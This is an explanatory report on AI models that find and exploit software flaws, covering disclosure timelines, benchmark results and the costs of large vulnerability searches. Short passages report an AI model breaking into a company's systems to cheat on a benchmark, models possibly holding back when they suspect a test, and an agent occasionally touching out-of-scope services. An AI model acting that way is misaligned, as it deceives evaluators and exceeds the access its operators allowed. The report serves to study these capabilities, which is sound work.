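# Finding software flaws first: AI leads and the temporary cyber advantage they give

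## Software flaws, patches and why being first matters

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner did not intend, such as read another user's files or take control of the machine. People have looked for these mistakes for decades by reading code and using automated testing tools, but people who are good at it have always been scarce. AI models are changing that. Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown flaws in real software in 2024. According to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human intervention.

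The most capable models reach a few organisations before they reach everyone else. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. Until others have an equally capable model, those with access to one can find flaws that others miss. They can have the flaws repaired, use them to break into systems, or keep them for later. The value of this lead depends largely on how quickly repairs reach people's machines compared with how soon another equally capable model arrives.

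### The basic terms

Here, "vulnerability" means a mistake in software, though the word is often used more broadly. CERT/CC, the US centre that relays flaw reports between finders and vendors, also includes configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems in its definition, *Vulnerability*.

An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability to cause a break-in or failure. Making one can be much harder than finding the flaw, and headlines often confuse the two. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes between a candidate report, which is only a suspicion that a flaw exists; an accepted vulnerability, which the people responsible for the software have confirmed; and an exploit chain, which combines flaws and techniques to gain access or control under real conditions. A large number of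 candidate reports is weak evidence of how many working exploits anyone could build.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know of or has not yet fixed. Usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for flaws unknown to the provider, while CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* also lists a meaning that depends on whether a fix exists. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. Security people call a flaw an N-day when it is public and has a patch but some machines are still unpatched.

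A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public record with a standard number for one disclosed vulnerability. The system dates from 1999. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, authorised organisations in many countries assign the numbers, and each record describes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 a year earlier. These counts measure disclosure, and only indirectly the number of flaws, because people keep some flaws secret and vendors repair others without announcing them.

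A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, so the label keeps moving to newer models. Many frontier models are closed: users reach them only through an interface that the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After such a release the developer can no longer ban users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards, as the UK government's AI Security Institute notes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

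### One flaw, from first line to last machine

The example below traces an invented flaw in an image-reading library that browsers, office computers and hospital scanners all use. Its steps broadly follow CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, and the dates are fictional.

| Date | What happens | Who gains by knowing first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2012 | A programmer writes the mistake into the library | Nobody yet |
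| 4 March 2026 | A security team's AI model finds it | The finder, who can report it, sell it or use it |
| 11 March 2026 | The team confirms the flaw and reports it to the vendor | The vendor, and any spy reading the vendor's mail |
| 10 May 2026 | The vendor puts the fix into its public source code | Attackers who watch the code, since users have nothing to install yet |
| 29 May 2026 | The vendor releases the patched version, with an advisory and a CVE | Users who update at once, or attackers who move faster than they do |
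| 28 June 2026 | Nine machines in ten have the patch | Attackers, but only against the tenth machine |
| August 2026 onward | Old scanners still run the flawed version | Any attacker who can copy a known exploit |

If an attacker had found the flaw before March, no update could have helped. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 such cases, in which attacks ran for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude, as many more attackers began using flaws that only a few had known about.

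The time between a vendor learning of a flaw and releasing a patch is harder to measure from outside. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered 3,758 flaws with public evidence of exploitation, but they could not find the date on which the vendor learned of any of them. Only 590 had any dated evidence of a patch. In 59 cases the evidence of exploitation clearly came before the evidence of a patch, by a median of 7.6 days, though most of these dates record when somebody listed the event and may be later than the event itself.

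A custom called coordinated disclosure governs this period. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes only after an agreed time. The usual limit, set out in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is 90 days from discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users can update before the details are out. The custom rests on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, and that assumption is weakening. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The invented vendor's 79 days from report to release would be fairly quick. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure program, the median has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year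 since 2016.

Publishing a patch also points attackers to the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the program before and after the change. Machines that have not yet updated still have the flaw. Vendors cannot easily avoid this, because users can install only what the vendor ships. For a long time the comparison was slow expert work, which gave users some weeks to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used.

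In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of that delay is left. They gave 18 Firefox security fixes to the model Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had put that fix into its public code 18 days before it released the patched browser, so an attacker with the same model could have had the exploit for more than two weeks before users could install the fix. The test used one component of the browser on its own, and a real attack also needs targets, a way to reach them and a way to avoid detection. Still, an hour is far shorter than WannaCry's 59 days. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that Microsoft released more than 600 fixes in July 2026 alone, a record. Attackers can use each fix to find the flaw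 it repairs.

### Three leads that people confuse

"The lead" in AI can mean a gap between two companies, between closed and open-weight models, or between two states, so the rival depends on which gap is meant.

One developer's lead over a competing company can be brief. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, and AISI ranks both among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed. The lead matters to the rest of the world mainly because one company's restrictions become much less effective once a competitor sells an equally capable model without them.

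When closed models lead open-weight ones, the rival can be anyone, including criminals. AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months in mid-2026.

When one state leads another, the rival is a foreign intelligence service or military. A company's lead does not automatically belong to its home state. Until the government gets access to the company's AI, a bank in the company's access program may be better equipped than the ministry that oversees banks.

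The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is different from the American lead over China, though the two are easily confused because some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. It therefore took about four months for a model with that ability to become available for anyone in any country to download. China may not have been four months behind, because Z.ai or the Chinese government could have had stronger models in private. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, the lag of open-weight models might have grown while China's own position stayed the same. If an American company published the weights of its best model, both gaps could close in a day.

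### Capability lag and head start

The capability lag is the time between one actor having a model with a given cyber ability and another actor having one that matches it. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls a similar window the "adaptation buffer". She explains that it closes because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as training the best model of the day gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. On her account, restrictions can lengthen the lag, but trying to make it permanent is a mistake.

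A lag is only time available, and the work of repair uses it up. The head start is what remains:

head start = capability lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

The length of a head start depends on who the rival is and how quickly users install the fix. Suppose the security team in the invented case received its model on 2 February 2026, and an equally capable open-weight model appeared 180 days later, on 1 August. The team took 37 days to find and confirm the flaw and 79 to fix it and release the fix, which took another 30 to reach 90% of machines. That makes 146 days and leaves a head start of 34. If a company's computers need six months after the release to reach the same share, the total rises to about 299 days and the head start becomes minus 119. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which patches for client software took even longer than that in enterprises. If users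 install the fix within the original 30 days but the rival is a state that matches the model after 60 days, the head start is minus 86.

The formula overstates the defenders' advantage in one respect. It assumes an attacker needs an equal model to find the flaw, but once the fix becomes public on 10 May, an attacker can study the fix instead, and a weaker model may be enough for that. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's public models, produced two exploits from the same Firefox patches with its safeguards switched off. The 34 days are therefore a margin only against independent discovery. The formula also understates the defenders' advantage in another respect, since a patch that reaches half the machines in time protects that half, and other defenses sometimes stop an attack through an unpatched flaw.

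### The dispute over a short lead

One side holds that even a few months' lead lets defenders search their own code, fix the flaws they find, and from then on catch mistakes before they ship, so that attackers who later get an equal model find much less. Anthropic hopes that Project Glasswing, its early-access program for chosen defenders, will help give them a "durable advantage". Some evidence supports this view. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Lbath and colleagues observe that the CVE records vendors and projects issue for their own software grew 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for those issued by outside parties, and suggest that code owners have gained the most so far. The argument depends largely on serious flaws being few enough to run out, and there is no sign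 of that yet in the code whose age the survey could establish.

The other side replies that flaws are found faster than they are fixed, or that the lead helps attack and secrecy as much as defense. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the scarce resource is now the labour needed to check reports and to review and release patches. Data from open-source software support this. Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026 maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that Anthropic sent after an outside firm's review and 5% of those it sent directly. A zero-day is also valuable to those who want to exploit it. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Governments that find flaws may keep them for their own operations, and the United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to do so. Public records do not settle the matter. For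 flaws attacked soon after disclosure, the median delay before the US government listed them as exploited has been two to five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues think this could mean that defenders are coping, or that attackers have yet to use the new models at scale.

### The decisions in order

Anyone who holds such a lead, or is affected by someone else's, faces the decisions in roughly the same order. They first have to establish whether one model is really ahead at finding and exploiting flaws. If it is, the holder has to run and pay for the search, and estimate how long the lead will last, because that affects who should get the model early. The search produces a store of unfixed flaws, which someone must guard until vendors write the fixes and users install them. The next step, checking whether early access protected anyone, is awkward.

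A state with a lead can also disclose a flaw or keep it secret, and it can try to hide its lead. It may consider sabotaging a rival's AI project, or using threats to turn a brief lead into lasting power. Before trying either, it needs to assess its own vulnerability, because its hospitals, banks and ministries run much of the same software as the rival's.

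## Checking whether one model is ahead at finding and exploiting flaws

The evidence for a lead is usually a test score, often from the company that built the model. Testers use short puzzles, exploit-writing benchmarks and full simulated attacks. Two models can score the same on the puzzles but very differently on the simulated attacks, so a score means little unless the reader knows what tasks the test included.

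### Single tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string of text in a system with a weakness, and the model must break in and retrieve it. A computer can check the answer, so these tasks are easy to run and repeat. Britain's AISI sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, averaged over five attempts with up to 50 million tokens each. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.) Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

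This is a big advance on 2025 but weak evidence of a lead over other models of spring 2026. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the tasks at AISI's easier apprentice level, and that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved roughly as many. On 285 hard capture-the-flag tasks in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, 70.5% to 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

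Easy tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. CyberGym gives a model a description of each of 1,507 known flaws and checks whether the model can make the program crash. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in the company's own testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 (Anthropic's June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview) and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had already reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. These scores don't establish that Z.ai has caught up, because strong models all score near the maximum achievable and the test can no longer show which is best. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats CyberGym as essentially saturated, partly because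 about one description in twenty is too vague to work from.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

Exploit-development benchmarks are harder. They start from a known flaw and measure how far the model gets in turning it into an attack, so they don't test whether the model can find flaws.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs inside web pages. The model receives a flawed build of V8 and the patch. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, on a scale that runs from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per flaw and reported the share of points won. The results are below, next to the capture-the-flag scores from the same assessment.

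| Model | ExploitBench (%) | Capture the flag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

The standard errors on ExploitBench are about one point, so the 16.5-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be noise, though the 2.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 might be.

Even 57.2 against 40.7 understates the difference in real attacks, because the average gives credit for partial progress and an attacker gains little from a half-finished exploit. The news site The Decoder reported that in the benchmark's original results, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points out of 16, less than twice GPT-5.5's 5.51. But Mythos Preview reached the top tier, full control over what code runs, on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Anthropic found that every model tested could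 trigger the flaws, but older ones got almost no further.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours and one attempt to run unauthorized code, with the usual defenses switched off and no partial credit. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, GPT-5.5 produced 120 and GPT-5.4 produced 54. No other model produced more than 15. The team told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way at all, so Mythos Preview's 157 exploits cover 17% of all the flaws but roughly 27% of the exploitable ones.

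Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the counting rule. Under the official rule, an exploit counted only if it used the flaw the model had received, which a second AI agent checked, and Mythos Preview led by 31%. If break-ins through any other flaw count too, the lead is only 8% (226 to 210). Wang and colleagues also re-ran the successful cases with standard defenses turned on, and Mythos Preview kept 45 exploits, more than twice GPT-5.5's 21. This last count seems the most relevant to real machines, which normally have those defenses on. On the Linux kernel, though, GPT-5.5 was ahead in every count for which the paper gives a breakdown, by 22 to 12 with defenses off and 8 to 3 with them on.

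The model that exploits the most flaws in total can also fail on some that a rival can exploit. GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that no other model in the comparison did. A defender with only the leading model could therefore judge a flaw harmless and put off fixing it, even though an attacker with the second-best model could exploit it.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Real intrusions take many steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still lose track of the overall attack. A cyber range tests for this with a simulated network in which the model starts with some access and has to complete the attack.

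AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

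A few weeks later GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. That conclusion relied on tests of the wrong version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that testers had used an early version, while Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one in April. In AISI's tests, the stronger version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The stronger version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

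With only ten attempts each, two equally good models that each have a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Six completions against three is therefore not much evidence on its own, and three against two is hardly any. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts. Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, is better still. On that index, the April version is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

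The ranges are also easier to attack than real networks. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The security firm Irregular builds a suite of challenges on real systems to get closer to real conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges and completed none of the long attack scenarios, though it often got through the early stages. AISI saw a similar pattern, with GLM-5.2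 matching Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on ranges. Estimates based only on narrow tasks will therefore understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### One benchmark, several scales

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, on November 5, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, gives the model's ExploitGym score as 48.5%. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that every figure in the announcement comes from OpenAI's own tests. The score is more than three times the 13.4% (120 out of 898) that GPT-5.5 got in May, but figures published in between suggest that OpenAI's best score did not rise that much in six months.

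| Date (2026) | Reported by | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| June | OpenAI, via Neowin | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | OpenAI, via Neowin | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November | OpenAI, via Bot Mutiny | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |
| November | OpenAI, via Bot Mutiny | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its score nearly doubles from one month to the next. GPT-5.6 Cyber appears worse than its predecessor, although The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that it had beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber on this benchmark. These results can all be true only if the test conditions changed at least twice. The likely changes are to the time limits, the software around the model, the selection of flaws or the number of attempts. The safest comparison is between the two November figures, 48.5% and 32.1%, which is a relative improvement of about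 50%.

ExploitBench has the same problem. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2, while OpenAI's comparison table for GPT-5.6, reproduced in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, lists it at 74.2%. The same table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 73.5% and Mythos 5 78%. Comparing Sol's score from OpenAI with Mythos Preview's from CAISI would put Sol 16 points ahead, but in OpenAI's table Sol is slightly behind Mythos Preview.

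Penligent reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the benchmark's September table, against 78.5% for Sol, which had gained five points since the earlier table. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a later model is better than Astra. Its 41 flaws are also public, so they may have been in a newer model's training data. OpenAI had the same concern and built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than Sol, with far fewer tokens, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Its advantage over Sol therefore does not seem to come from memorized flaws.

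OpenAI's work on Linux provides a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Bot Mutiny reports that, with the same surrounding software, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166. GPT-6 Cyber is from a newer generation and has extra security training, while Sol is a general model, so the gap reflects both differences.

### What else distorts a comparison

Tight limits on time or tokens favour the weaker model. The Decoder reports that in AISI's results on The Last Ones, older models stop improving early, while the newest keep improving steeply past a million tokens. In ExploitGym, when given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, but Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. A thirty-minute test would have hidden much of the difference. Testers should therefore report scores at several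 budgets, and ideally the cost of each, because a determined state can spend more than a benchmark allows.

A model's results also depend on its prompts and the software around it. In the ExploitGym runs, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models did not, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of instructions may favour one model. Differences in instructions probably do not explain Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but they could account for some of the 37-exploit gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

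SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in a headline that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos" at finding bugs. The headline was based on a test by the security company Semgrep, which compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding tool, not with Mythos. The test covered one type of flaw, in which a program gives a user someone else's records without checking permission. On a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Claude Code, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep's own purpose-built pipeline scored 53–61%, so the choice of tools made more difference than the choice between those two models.

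Safeguards can lower a score to almost nothing. OpenAI measures how often a model completes requests for advanced attack work, and The Hacker News reports rates of 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits in ExploitGym, down from 120. Whether to test with safeguards on or off depends on who the rival is. A rival with an ordinary account gets the filtered model, so the filtered score applies. The developer's own staff, its chosen partners and anyone who steals the model may get the unfiltered one. For an open-weight model, only the unfiltered score is relevant, because users can remove the safeguards. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left in place any tendency to refuse that the models had learned in training, so its scores may still be somewhat low.

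Finally, a model may suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, and lists awareness of being evaluated among the limits on its alignment findings. A model that suspects a test might get a lower cyber score because it holds back, or a higher one because it takes the network to be fake and attacks more freely. Models also cheat on tests. In one case that Epoch AI analyses, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a benchmark. Testers therefore need to check how a model earned its score, as ExploitGym's second agent does.

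### Could a small model find the same flaws?

Most of the evidence so far concerns exploiting flaws, and the case for a lead in finding them is weaker. The best-known objection comes from AISLE, a security startup, which claims that some small open models, when shown the relevant code, can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, many defenders could search in parallel with cheap models, and restricting access to the best model would protect much less than it seems to.

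Epoch AI takes this seriously and adds the case of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Companies in Project Glasswing disclosed far more flaws after they got the model, but they also got up to $100 million in credits to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget.

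The usual reply is that AISLE's test skips the hard parts. Somebody had already picked out the right piece of code from a very large program, and somebody had already proved that the flaw was real. Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple way to see why this matters:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of producing candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ number of confirmed flaws

As an invented example, suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model costs $1,000 to run and finds nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, or about 5,000. An expert takes an hour, at $100, to check each report, which adds about $500,000 and brings the cost of each confirmed flaw to about $56,000. A stronger model costs $20,000 to run and finds the same nine flaws. It tests each suspected flaw before reporting it, so it raises only nine false alarms.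 Including the expert's checks, each confirmed flaw then costs about $2,400, so using the small model is about 23 times as expensive.

The comparison depends mainly on whether checking the small model's reports requires the stronger model. If ordinary software could check each report for a dollar, the cost per confirmed flaw would fall to under $700, making the small model much cheaper to use. Pesoli and colleagues stress that results come from the whole pipeline of models and testing tools, not from a model's unaided opinion that a flaw exists. The closely grouped scores on CyberGym also suggest that many models can now trigger a flaw once they have a correct description of it, which is a large part of proving it real. Proving how dangerous a flaw is is harder, and exploit benchmarks show large gaps between models on that task.

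Epoch AI's view is in between. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. It thinks this may be enough to matter in practice because it saves so much human time. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes its search for flaws in Linux, is more favourable to large models and reports that stronger models found more flaws.

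A direct test would give both models the same unfamiliar code, tools and budget, and count the confirmed flaws. This is difficult to standardise. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the results of real searches depend on the system chosen, the searchers' tools and timing, and luck, and that nobody can use a flaw as a clean test once it is public. As of June 2026, strong models had already exhausted every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. An organisation with private code is better placed than the public to make the comparison, because it can run a cheap model and an expensive one over the same unpublished code. It can then compare the spending and staff hours per confirmed flaw, including the hours spent on false alarms.

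## Running a large search for flaws: stages, yield and cost

OpenAI has published the results and costs of its two searches of the Linux kernel, the first by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and the second by GPT-6 Cyber, then unreleased, in October. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the October run reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. The run cost $1.21 million in API credits, the fees a customer pays to use a model, or $1,279 per exploitable flaw.

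All 948 are local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who already has a limited account on a machine become its administrator but don't give access to someone without an account.

### Who does what

A search of this size uses many AI agents, each with a narrow task. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how OpenAI divided the work.

| Stage | Who does it | Result in the October run |
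|---|---|---|
| Choose code | Scout agents pick the parts most worth checking | Targets from millions of lines |
| Flag suspects | Analyst agents read those parts | 2,308 possible flaws |
| Reproduce | Triage agents try to trigger each suspect on an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 flaws |
| Grade severity | Exploit agents test what an attacker could gain | 1,169 exploits for 948 distinct flaws |
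| Draft a patch | Agents write a candidate fix | 948 drafts |
| Hand over | Researchers review the findings and send them to the Linux maintainers | Hundreds of reports by early November |

Reproduction ruled out a quarter of the suspected flaws before any expert had to read about them. It has to be run in isolation, partly because the agents may attack things they shouldn't. In an OpenAI test that Bot Mutiny describes, GPT-6 Cyber left out-of-scope services alone in all cases with its safety instructions and in 99.93% of cases without them. The failure rate without them, about seven in 10,000, is not negligible for a search that makes thousands of attempts.

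Models often get severity wrong. When outside firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. People also underrate flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were worse than their existing records indicated. Ratings go out of date as models improve. Opus 4.6 found a set of Firefox flaws but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the same flaws, it produced working exploits 181 times. An organisation that judged some flaws "probably harmless" a year ago has reason to rate them again.

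The last stage is still slow. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces it again, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar effort with OpenAI, called Patch the Planet. The company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs from the first week, but only 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, with many other findings still in private disclosure.

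### Earlier searches

Google's Big Sleep is a joint project of its security researchers and its AI lab DeepMind. In 2024, Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into phones and browsers, and SQLite's developers fixed it before the flawed code reached an official release. In 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described how the security researcher Sean Heelan found a Linux zero-day using OpenAI's o3 model without any surrounding software.

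DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whole pipelines in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and patch, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but each task gave the system a chosen program with a flaw to look for, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of searching a whole kernel.

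Two months later, OpenAI announced its own agent, which finds, confirms and helps fix flaws, in *Introducing Aardvark*. By April 2026, human checking had become the bottleneck. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had used the company's coding tool to find several remotely exploitable Linux flaws, one dating from 2003. According to the blogger mathewsachin (2026), Carlini also had hundreds of candidates that he had not had time to check.

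### What the stronger model added

GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI spent more than twice as much on the GPT-6 Cyber run, so the ratio doesn't measure the gain from a stronger model alone.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Cyber, October | October ÷ July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaws | 166 | 948 | 5.7 |
| API cost | $513,690 | $1.21 million | 2.4 |
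| Cost per flaw | $3,095 | $1,279 | 0.41 |

If OpenAI had given Sol the October budget and Sol had kept finding flaws at the same rate, it would have found about 392, and GPT-6 Cyber's advantage would have been 2.4 to 1. If Sol had found nothing more with the extra money, the advantage would have stayed at 5.7 to 1. With equal spending, the advantage would probably have been between these two figures, because a search tends to find the easier flaws first.

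Even that range is rough. OpenAI sets the price of both models, so a dollar may not buy the same amount of computing on each. GPT-6 Cyber also searched the kernel after three more months of fixes, which should have made flaws harder to find. In June, The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 Linux privilege escalation exploits from OpenAI's Daybreak program, but that earlier count is even less comparable because it came from a broader effort across several systems.

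It is unclear whether spending more on Sol could match the results of a better model. At July's cost per flaw, Sol would have needed about $2.9 million to reach 948 flaws, which many governments could afford. But the cost per flaw would almost certainly rise as the search went on, and some flaws may be too hard for Sol however much is spent. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how many of Sol's 166 flaws were also among the 948 or had already been fixed, and how fast Sol's finds were slowing when its run stopped.

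If a defender with Sol had spent the full October budget, found 392 flaws and fixed them all, an attacker with GPT-6 Cyber would still have had at least 556 flaws the defender had missed.

### What $1,279 buys

The $1,279 cost per flaw is an average over a large run, so spending that amount doesn't guarantee finding one. But an attacker doesn't need all 948 flaws. If flaws turned up evenly through the search, 1% of the budget, about $12,000, would yield about nine. An attacker could also stop at the first useful flaw and skip the draft patches, whose cost is included in the $1,279.

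A defender keeps paying after the search ends. Suppose an expert takes one day, at $800, to review and report each of the 948 flaws. That adds about $758,000 and raises the cost per reported flaw to roughly $2,080, not including fixes. The published price also excludes the cost of the engineers who built the pipeline.

For a criminal group, then, access is a bigger obstacle than money. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers, and its public models refuse most advanced attack work. The group could steal access or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Until then, the low price mostly benefits people whom OpenAI has approved. The price is also hard to compare with the millions that brokers offer for iPhone zero-days, because a local Linux flaw is only one part of an attack and the group first needs a way onto the machine.

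A small state is in a similar position, although it can ask for access openly. The whole Linux search cost less than many governments spend on a single software contract. A small state has little reason to repeat it, because every Linux user can install the resulting fixes for free. It would do better to search software that nobody else will, such as its tax system or its population register. If its government is outside the access program, it may be unable to buy the search even if it has the $1.2 million.

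### The third that people were discussing in public

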